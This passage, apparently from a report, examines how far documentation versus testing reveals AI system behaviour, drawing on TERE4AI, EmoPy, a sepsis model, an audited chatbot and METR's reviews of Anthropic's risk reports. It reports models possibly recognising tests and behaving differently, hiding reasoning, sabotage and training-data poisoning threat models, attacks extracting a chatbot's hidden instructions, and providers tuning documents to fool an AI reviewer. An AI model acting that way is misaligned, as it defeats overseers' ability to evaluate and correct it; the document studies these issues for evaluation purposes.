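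TERE4AI reads the documentation, but not the code, to find facts such as the system's field of use and degree of autonomy. It keeps a proposed fact only if the supporting quotation appears in the text, and a person can correct the list. A fixed set of rules then determines the system's risk level under the Act. One language model writes requirements for the system, each linked to the relevant wording of the Act, and another checks them. The output is a list of these requirements, without an assessment of whether the system meets them.

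The researchers tried the tool on two programs. One ranks job applicants' CVs, and the other identifies structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. They chose both from 128 public repositories, partly because their documentation stated the facts needed to determine the risk level. Five experts in AI ethics then assessed the proposed facts, the risk levels and a sample of the requirements.

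| | CV ranking | Medical scans |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation files read | 3 | 2 |
| Facts left unknown, out of 44 | 38 | 39 |
| Requirements generated | 126 | 124 |
| Requirements in the experts' sample | 18 | 19 |
| Experts who agreed that the system is high-risk | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A majority of the experts considered all 15 proposed facts correct and rated all 37 sampled requirements as correct and complete. The experts disagreed about the medical program's risk level. One thought the Act prohibited it, another could not tell, and two commented that the documentation alone did not support the rule behind the tool's classification.

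The list of unknown facts may be the most useful output for a reviewer, who can turn it into questions for the provider. Not every gap is a fault, however. For example, some of the facts concern practices that the Act prohibits, and few developers would think to write that their CV tool does not engage in them.

The study also shows why a high rate of agreement can be uninformative. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the same 37 requirements, and its verdicts on correctness and completeness matched the experts' majority on all of them. A program that always answered "good" would have done equally well, because the majority found nothing to criticise on either criterion. On clarity, the majority objected to two requirements. The model approved both and objected to four others that the experts considered clear. Two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that the agreement on the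 other criteria is not evidence that the model can find faults. The experts were not lawyers, and Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim that the requirements are legally sufficient.

### Documents written to satisfy an AI reviewer

If providers know that a language model will assess their files, they may tailor the files to it. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to obtain a good assessment. Providers can already tailor files to human assessors, but they cannot test many drafts on them. If they have access to the model, or to one that scores files similarly, they can reword a file until its score rises, without changing the system.

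Gemini 2.5 Pro's differences from the experts' median had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If these differences came entirely from wording and varied randomly between drafts, the best of ten drafts would score roughly 1.1 points higher than the average draft, enough to turn a 3 into a 4. The true gain is probably smaller, since some of the model's errors would recur however the provider phrased the facts. But a provider that revises deliberately, instead of at random, could gain more.

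Reviewers can make it harder for a document's wording to sway the model by asking narrower questions. Reassuring prose can raise an overall compliance score, but rewording gains little when the model is asked for the number of test images of people over 70 and the sentence that states it. TERE4AI's rule about quotations helps because a person can check each quotation quickly, though it doesn't protect against a false sentence in the document, which the model will quote accurately.

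AI reviewers are also cheap enough to run repeatedly on checks that would exhaust a person. A model can read the whole file once for each requirement, compare every pair of figures for the same quantity and list the claims that no test supports. These checks add most where human readers are weakest, and a false alarm wastes only the time someone spends looking at the passage.

Before relying on any reviewer, human or AI, a team can repeat the BMJ experiment on a small scale. The team takes a file it knows well, plants faults of the kinds that matter (a test set from the wrong version, a missing age group, a threshold chosen after the test) and counts how many the reviewer finds. It can estimate the rate of false alarms by also giving the reviewer the unaltered file. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds three of ten planted faults, the 95% interval for the true rate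 runs from 11% to 60%, while for 30 out of 100 it runs from 22% to 40%. Checking several files containing that many faults would be a heavy workload for a human reviewer, but an AI reviewer could finish in an afternoon, and the team can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

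## Why documents do not settle how a trained system behaves

Even after a provider has corrected every error in a technical file, a reviewer who relies on it could still be wrong about the system. Training may leave open how the system behaves in conditions that nobody tested. The system may have changed since its developers wrote the file, or people may use it in a setting unlike the test setting. The developers may have reported only their better results, or may never have taken the measurement that would have exposed a fault. These problems are separate from that of developers knowingly writing something false.

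### Behaviour that training leaves open

Suppose a model scores the fear in a face from two features, *x*₁ for how wide the eyes are and *x*₂ for how high the eyebrows are. It computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and in every training and test image the two features happen to be equal. Only the sum of the weights then affects the results, so a model that uses only the eyes (*w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0) does exactly as well as one that uses only the eyebrows (*w*₁ = 0, *w*₂ = 1). The two models disagree about a visitor with wide eyes and level eyebrows. Someone who knew the data, the code and the test results still couldn't predict which model the training had produced. With a neural network, it may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training data.

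In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable because their test scores match. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in the random seed. The models scored nearly the same on standard tests, but their performance diverged on corrupted images, on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and across skin types.

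Language models vary in a similar way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two fine-tuned copies of a model that both have an accuracy of 60%, although their predictions overlap on only 20% of the test items. Two sets that each cover 60% of the items must share at least 20%, so the example shows how much models with equal scores can differ, not how much they usually do. But in a hiring tool, even a much larger overlap would mean that some applicants' results depended on the random seed.

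The effect has not disappeared in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion parameters, identical except for the random seed. Results varied more between these runs than they did after any change the researchers made to the data or the training recipe. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Training made those properties consistent, but not the models' performance on the tasks. Three runs are too few to measure the variation well, and this type of model (a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its parameters at a time) may be unusually sensitive to the seed.

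Models that perform alike can also differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that copies of a small language model trained from different random seeds learned to resolve ambiguous words at much the same pace, but the parts of the network that mattered most for this task were in different layers from copy to copy. If a provider's documentation explains how a model works internally, the reviewer should check that the explanation is based on the copy in use.

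A reviewer can ask how many random seeds the developers tried, how much the results varied and which copy they released. If they trained only one copy, nobody knows how much of its behaviour came from the seed. Tests of that copy are still evidence about it, but only for the conditions they covered.

### Changes after the file was written

A provider can alter how a system behaves without changing the model. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of an advisory chatbot that counts as high-risk under the AI Act because it deals with creditworthiness. It answers 12,000 queries a day by looking up passages in a library of 84,000 documents and passing them to a language model. The company documented it with a FactSheet, IBM's format for describing AI systems.

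Staff regularly rebuilt the library without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The second figure could be an average over several runs, since 7.1% of 500 is 35.5, which isn't a whole number of answers. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody updated the FactSheet, which still gave the metrics from deployment.

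A hash of the model file would not have revealed the change, because the weights stayed the same. Staff also edited the chatbot's standing instructions three times in eight weeks without a compliance review. Paul and Nandy point out that such edits do not clearly amount to a "substantial modification", the condition for a new conformity assessment under the AI Act. A version record should therefore cover everything that affects the output, including the instructions, the library and the settings.

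### A sepsis model in other hospitals

A well-known conflict between a maker's figures and outside tests concerns a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US health-records software company, supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. Such models are usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

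Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises their results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which means that about one alert in eight was correct. At these rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would identify 33, miss 67 and raise about 242 false alarms (33 / 0.12 − 33).

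Epic's figures may still have been correct for the hospitals they came from. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside validations of the same model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how staff record data. When calculating AUC, some researchers also count each patient once, while others count every prediction made during a stay. A buyer who read only Epic's figures would not have known where in this range their hospital would fall.

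Even a model that ranks patients equally well everywhere can be much less useful in some places. Let *s* be its sensitivity, *c* its specificity (the share of healthy patients for whom it raises no alert) and π the share of patients who develop sepsis. The positive predictive value is

PPV = *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)).

If a sepsis alert system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, 57% of its alerts are correct on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, but only 22% are correct on a ward where 5% do. A reviewer who knows the sensitivity and specificity can do this calculation for the intended setting, but must assume that both are the same there.

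Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version was a formula with fixed coefficients, but the second is "locally trained", as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Hospitals that use the same product may therefore run different trained models, and no single accuracy figure describes them all.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model does better in outside tests, but its results still vary by site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, with large differences between institutions. The model produced many alerts and had a low positive predictive value. This variation is not evidence that Epic made a false claim. The study recommends that each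 hospital validate the model locally.

Reviewers of medical AI will seldom find external or multicentre validation studies in the documentation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 scoping review, recorded such validation in only 15 publications, 5.5% of those it analysed in detail.

### Selected results and false ones

Developers usually run more tests than they mention in a summary. In its article on EmoPy, Thoughtworks highlights that the network correctly classifies nine out of ten new images when the emotions are disgust, happiness and surprise. The same article gives the full results, which cover seven sets of emotions, with validation accuracies from 56.37% to 96.24%. The lowest accuracy is for the set that Autischer and colleagues assumed RIOT used. If Thoughtworks had published only the highlight, it would still have been accurate, but readers could not have seen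 how much the accuracy varied between sets.

Selection can inflate a score even when developers don't intend to mislead. Suppose they train 20 equally good copies of a model, and the test scores have a standard deviation of two percentage points. On typical assumptions, the best score will be nearly four points above the average, and most of that lead will vanish on new data. EmoPy's developers chose among several network designs by their validation accuracy, so the chosen design's score is probably a little too high. Testing that design on images that played no part in the choice would avoid the problem.

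If a file is accurate but incomplete, the reviewer can ask more questions and expect honest answers. But a provider that has invented a test result can also invent the answers, so the reviewer needs evidence the provider could not easily alter, such as a laboratory's own copy of its report, or has to repeat the test. If a system behaves worse than its documentation suggests, that does not by itself indicate dishonesty, because an outdated file or a new setting could also explain it.

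### The rebuilt emotion recognition system

Developers often publish little besides accuracy, so a fault that accuracy doesn't measure can go unnoticed. Autischer and colleagues believe they found such a fault in EmoPy, which they had assessed from its documentation in 2025 and judged to perform well enough for its task. For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, published in January 2026, they rebuilt EmoPy's network from its published design, metrics and confusion matrices. They trained and tested this baseline model, then improved it and assessed the improved version with the same Fraunhofer catalogue they had used in 2025.

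The baseline's accuracy was 53.88%. Its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen emotion, was only about 27%. They also calculated the entropy of its predictions,

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄),

where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of the four emotions. Entropy is zero if one emotion gets all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, if all four get 25%. The baseline's was 1.38, so it must have split the probability almost evenly for nearly every image.

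The enhanced model has three convolutional blocks instead of two, over 300,000 parameters, and a different loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). It did better on all three measures.

| | Guessing among four emotions | Baseline rebuild | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | 25% | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.386 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
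| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | about −27 points | about +10.5 points |

Autischer and colleagues conclude that testing revealed a serious reliability problem that the documented accuracy had hidden. They judge that the enhanced model meets the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Testing produced new information, but the low confidence is a weaker example of this than it seems.

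Nobody tested the original system. The team concedes that the rebuild may behave differently in some cases, and its reported parameter count does not match the published one. They tried to match EmoPy's documented accuracy and confusion matrices, but these only record which emotion scored highest, so two networks can match on both and still differ widely in confidence. The 27% therefore describes the rebuild, and the confidence of the model in RIOT remains unknown.

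The documents alone also showed that the original model performed poorly. Thoughtworks had reported a validation accuracy of 56.37%, and only 60.64% on the images the model had trained on. It had also written that the model "doesn't generalize well" from one collection of faces to the other. The reliability target for the enhanced model was a minimum accuracy of 60%. The 2025 assessment had no threshold, but anyone who applied the 60% minimum to the validation accuracy in this article would have rejected the original model without running it.

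### How the confidence may have been calculated

The low confidence may also be partly an artefact. The rebuild has the same kind of final layer and loss function as EmoPy's network. The layer's four outputs, *z*₁ to *z*₄, are each zero or positive but need not add up to 1. Training compares them with a target that has a 1 for the correct emotion and 0 for the others. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two,

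cos = *z*ₖ / √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + *z*₃² + *z*₄²),

where *k* is the correct emotion. Multiplying all four outputs by ten leaves the cosine unchanged, so training shapes the ratios between the outputs but not their size.

To report a confidence, the testers had to convert these outputs into probabilities, but the paper gives no formula for this. The usual method is softmax,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃) + exp(*z*₄)),

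and its result depends heavily on the size of the outputs. The loss function would treat all the outputs in this table as equally perfect if the first emotion were correct.

| Outputs | Confidence with softmax | Entropy with softmax | Confidence after dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 27% | 1.385 | 100% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 48% | 1.27 | 100% |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 98% | 0.12 | 100% |

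A network that clearly singled out one emotion could thus have produced almost exactly the reported figures, simply because its outputs were small.

Dividing each output by the sum of the outputs would suit this loss function better. Suppose that among images the network cannot distinguish, a share *q*ᵢ show emotion *i*. The average cosine is highest when the outputs are proportional to these shares, so a network that learned perfectly would give the right probabilities after division, and its average confidence would equal its accuracy. A confidence of 27% would be strange for a network that is right 54% of the time. The 27% figure suggests that the testers used softmax, though a badly trained network could also produce it. The rebuild's code is public, so a reader could probably settle this without running anything.

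The enhanced model uses cross-entropy loss, which does train softmax probabilities, so some of the rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% may come from the change of loss function rather than from better recognition of emotions. The rise in accuracy is separate evidence of improvement, although the two figures for accuracy come from different sets of images.

A model that always reported 100% confidence would have an entropy of zero, however often it was wrong, so high confidence does not show that a model is reliable. The enhanced model's confidence is about ten percentage points higher than its test accuracy, which suggests that it is overconfident. The confidence figure is also almost equal to the model's accuracy on the training images, 78.75%, so a reviewer should ask which images it comes from. Overconfidence would matter in a system that refers uncertain cases to a person, because some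 wrong predictions would look certain and not be referred.

The enhanced model's accuracy of 45.61% for people over 70 is a better example of what testing can add. No document about EmoPy contained results by age, and no calculation could have produced them. Accuracy also differed by race, from nearly 70% for white people to 62% for African Americans. Someone still had to judge whether these results were acceptable. Autischer and colleagues accepted the low figure for older people because they could not find more training images and because older people are not RIOT's main audience. Yet in their summary they describe the demographic gaps as acceptable in every category they tested, even though accuracy for the oldest group was more than 22 points below the others. The same team built the model, set the targets, ran the tests and decided that it passed.

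### Failures in two systems in use

Paul and Nandy offer broader evidence because they examined complete systems in use. They wrote 43 automated checks based on the AI Act and ran them on an advisory chatbot and on a system that writes 3,500 marketing texts a day. A team of lawyers and engineers had audited both systems by hand. The audit and the checks produced the same 12 findings, eight for the chatbot and four for the marketing system. None of these findings appeared in the companies' existing documents, a FactSheet and a model card.

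The documents in question were summaries, however, and half the findings came from other records.

| | Findings that needed the system's outputs | Findings from records, logs and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory chatbot | More made-up answers after changes to the library<br>23% of 200 attacks extracted its hidden instructions, and 8% drew out prohibited advice<br>Advice varied with the user's apparent background | No log of a setting that makes answers vary<br>Staff reviewed only 50 answers a day<br>No documented source for a third of the fine-tuning data<br>A new capability missing from the risk register<br>No compliance review of edited instructions |
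| Marketing system | No machine-readable label on generated texts<br>Product descriptions varied with the customer's apparent background<br>Filter passed 34% of 150 subtly misleading claims | No record of which past texts dominated the fine-tuning data |

A reviewer with access to internal records could have made all the findings in the right-hand column and noticed that nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks or for bias. Running the chatbot showed how serious those omissions were. For example, it gave prohibited advice in 8% of attacks, a fault that its provider needs to fix.

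Some of the findings depend on definitions, such as what counts as detecting a drop in quality. Paul and Nandy consider 50 reviewed answers a day far too few to detect a 5% drop with 95% confidence. If 5% of answers are bad, reviewing 59 gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points can take about 380.

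The pass mark for attacks depends partly on the documentation as well. It is

pass mark = max(*floor*, *baseline* − δ),

where the baseline is the robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the loss it declares tolerable, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. A provider that claims less robustness can therefore face an easier test, unless the floor is high.

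The evidence is limited because Paul and Nandy do not name the companies and evaluated their own tool on only two systems. Its results matched the manual audit perfectly, but both may have missed the same failures. The tool can still save work. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the tool had flagged.

### How tests mislead

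Tests can mislead too, because they cover few of the inputs a system will meet. If a chatbot answers 500 random queries without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 0.6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At 12,000 queries a day, that would be about 72 wrong answers daily. This limit applies only to queries like those in the test.

Tests also miss whatever their designers did not think to measure. To detect bias, Paul and Nandy compared eight features of the chatbot's answers, such as how cautious or how specific they were, while varying the user's apparent background. They acknowledge that this method will miss other kinds of bias, and that passing certifies only that the chatbot meets the criteria in the code.

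A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only then. A language model may be able to tell a test from real use without anyone having programmed it to, for instance because test questions are unusually tidy or the customers in them are obviously fictional. A test that finds no problems is then weak evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use, and asking more questions of the same kind does not help.

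These are good reasons to doubt a test, but they are rarely reasons to prefer documents. Most written evidence about a model's behaviour is a report of tests, so it has the same weaknesses. The reader also has to trust that the provider tested the right version and reported all the results. Someone who can run the system can at least repeat a surprising result, reword the questions to resemble real use, or try a condition that the provider left out.

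Records of real use are an important exception. Incident reports and logs cover questions people asked in ordinary use, when there was no test for the model to detect. If users had complained about the chatbot's wrong answers, their complaints might have revealed the effect of the new library before anyone ran the 500 questions. But logs help only if someone recognises the failures in them, and users may never complain about wrong advice that sounds plausible.

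### What documents show that tests do not

A test can show that a system fails without showing why. According to its readme, EmoPy relies on public datasets because its developers wanted it to be free and open, while commercial projects regularly train on millions of private images. The best public dataset they had found contained around 30,000 images. Someone reading the readme can see that a shortage of data is a likely cause of EmoPy's errors, and that the developers knew about the shortage.

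The origin of data can be just as hard to infer from outputs. About 14,000 of the 42,000 expert examples used to fine-tune the advisory chatbot came from a contractor with no documented quality process. The chatbot might have learned errors from those examples that appear only on rare topics, even if it answers every test question well.

Documents also record what the developers intended, which a tester needs to know to call a behaviour a fault. For example, EmoPy's original design assumed controlled lighting, so poor results in a dark room would not count against it.

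Code can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test. All four of EmoPy's outputs can be zero for the same face, which would leave the program no basis for choosing an emotion. Thousands of test images might never trigger this, but a reader can see the possibility in a single line of code and ask how the program handles it.

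## Reviewing a developer's risk report with less and with more access

METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For one, it saw a single internal report, and for another, it had eleven weeks of company data and interviews. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, but its reasons and its opinion of Anthropic's evidence changed.

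The reviews are not quite documentation-only assessments, because METR had tested many of Anthropic's Claude models for other projects and its staff knew more about the models than was in the reports.

### October 2025: a report, a checklist and follow-up questions

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument rested on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also examined nine specific ways the models could cause harm, such as poisoning the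 training data of future models.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and earlier internal evidence about the model's autonomy. Anthropic's staff also answered METR's questions in writing and in calls.

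Early on, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. This is a list of assumptions that the reviewer needs to make, each of which the developer confirms or doesn't, with a brief explanation. There were ten, including:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model had never been seen performing badly on purpose in tests.
- There was no known reason for the model's written reasoning to look more innocent than it was. In particular, training had not penalised the model for writing about deception.
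- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's capabilities could be.

A reviewer reading documents often can't tell whether a fact is missing because it is unimportant or because it is inconvenient. A checklist helps because once the developer has confirmed that it knows of no inconvenient fact it left out, omitting one makes that confirmation false. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

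The checklist exposed one error. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and it revised parts of the report. A model that training has penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Finding the mistake required access to the training records but did not require running the model. METR would not have found it by reading the report more carefully.

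Other answers were harder to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also planned to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff would recognise a wrong answer, METR would miss it 80% of the time with one interview, and would need 11 independent interviews for a 90% chance of catching it.

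### How METR rated the argument

METR rated each of the report's major claims in three ways. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and expresses the right amount of confidence. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Agreement is whether METR believed the claim, based on evidence from any source. The ratings can differ because a reviewer may believe a claim that its author argued badly.

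The ratings for rigour and information depend on the worst issue that METR found.

| Worst issue found | Effect on the report's main conclusion | Rating of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None, or minor | Very unlikely to change it | Sufficient |
| Significant | Creates real uncertainty about the claim, but does not affect the main conclusion | Non-critical |
| Critical | Likely to affect it | Critical |

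METR rated 16 claims and found no critical issues. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

The published review lists three significant issues. METR thought a model might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in words, especially if training had discouraged such reasoning. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests still worked if the model could tell it was being tested. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, a difficulty that depends on the company's own precautions.

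These are serious objections to the argument, but METR did not think they changed its conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The issues are therefore "non-critical" only to this conclusion about this model, and they could be critical in a report on a model capable enough to carry out the sabotage.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, compared with nine and three in the published version. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than half of the original ones by changing the report or answering METR's questions. The models stayed the same throughout, so the drop is evidence of a better report rather than safer models.

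### March and May 2026: the right conclusion on weak evidence

In 2026, METR began publishing two reviews of each Anthropic risk report, one of the version it first received and one of Anthropic's revision. It recommends that people read the review of the original, which shows what the developer produced without an outsider's help. The review of the revision shows how good a report can become with that help.

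The March reviews concern sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The full review, METR (2026), also lists METR's own measurements of the model among its evidence.

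The May reviews concern a different danger, that AI might automate research and development. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating R&D in any field was very low, based partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and unhelpful framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that AI might substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do the research alone.

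METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating a major field. Anthropic then corrected the miscounted answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises no further issues about how the company presented its evidence, but METR still did not think the evidence was sufficient.

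In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's argument for it inadequate. METR had better reasons to believe the conclusion than the report gave, but a reviewer can make up for a weak argument this way only when such reasons exist. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covered Model 2, an internal model the company had no plans to release, so there would be no weeks of public use to make up for gaps in the argument.

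### 20 October 2026: the internal report alone

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong capabilities it didn't know about or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

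METR's review of that argument comes closest to a strictly documentation-only assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the internal version of the report and that their review is relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the alignment training and the safeguards.

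That reason will not last as models improve. In October 2025, METR had also relied heavily on limited capabilities. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR agreed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, but thought very expensive supporting software might let it do hour-long programming tasks reliably. To get the same verdict for much stronger models, a developer will need better evidence that the models are aligned or that its safeguards work.

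On alignment, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. An assessment that would probably come out as "low" even if the risk were higher is only weak evidence that the risk is low, so "best guess" fairly describes their agreement.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, however carefully they read it. The examples did not change METR's best guess about the overall risk, presumably because METR had not put much weight on the monitoring.

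METR reviewed the August report's claims about misalignment and automated research, but its reviews are not evidence that the other sections are accurate. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in one of those other sections, on chemical and biological weapons. The report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on its platforms for human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the public version of Claude, because the platforms were separate from it.

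### 5 November 2026: eleven weeks of internal data

METR reviewed the automated research section of the same report with far more information. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staffing data and employee surveys, though the company could decline individual requests. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. This review had the best access of the five, but it still relied on records and conversations. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

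In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate combines several kinds of evidence, and the published part has a wide range.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
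| Uncertainty from each model's score alone | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Paces that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 or 3 |

The figure of 1.4 comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), which also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

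Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress could explain the data on public models. Adding the data on unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less plausible.

METR then compared this evidence with what Anthropic had published. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found that the August report had understated the acceleration. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause.

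The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was literally consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

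Anyone with the private report could have found this problem with simple arithmetic. The eleven weeks of data helped METR with a harder question, whether the report's figures were about right. For some purposes, then, an unredacted document may be nearly as useful as much broader access, and it is far easier for a developer to provide.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion is firmer than METR's "plausible", but it concerns November rather than July. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy counts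 expected as well as observed acceleration, so tests of the current models could not have settled whether Anthropic had met it.

### What the comparison can show about access

The May and November reviews are the most similar pair, since METR wrote both about automated research at the same company. But too many other things changed between them for a comparison to isolate the effect of more access.

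| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report under review | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable ones | Models as of 15 July 2026 |
| METR's access | The report, some further internal material and information from an earlier review | The private report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Low |
| METR's view of the report | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion | Acceleration understated, early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

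AI may have contributed much more to Anthropic's research in July than in February, in which case a reviewer with the same access both times would also have become more worried. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research in the meantime, so the reviewers were answering slightly different questions. The two reviews of the August report have nearly the same date but cover different dangers.

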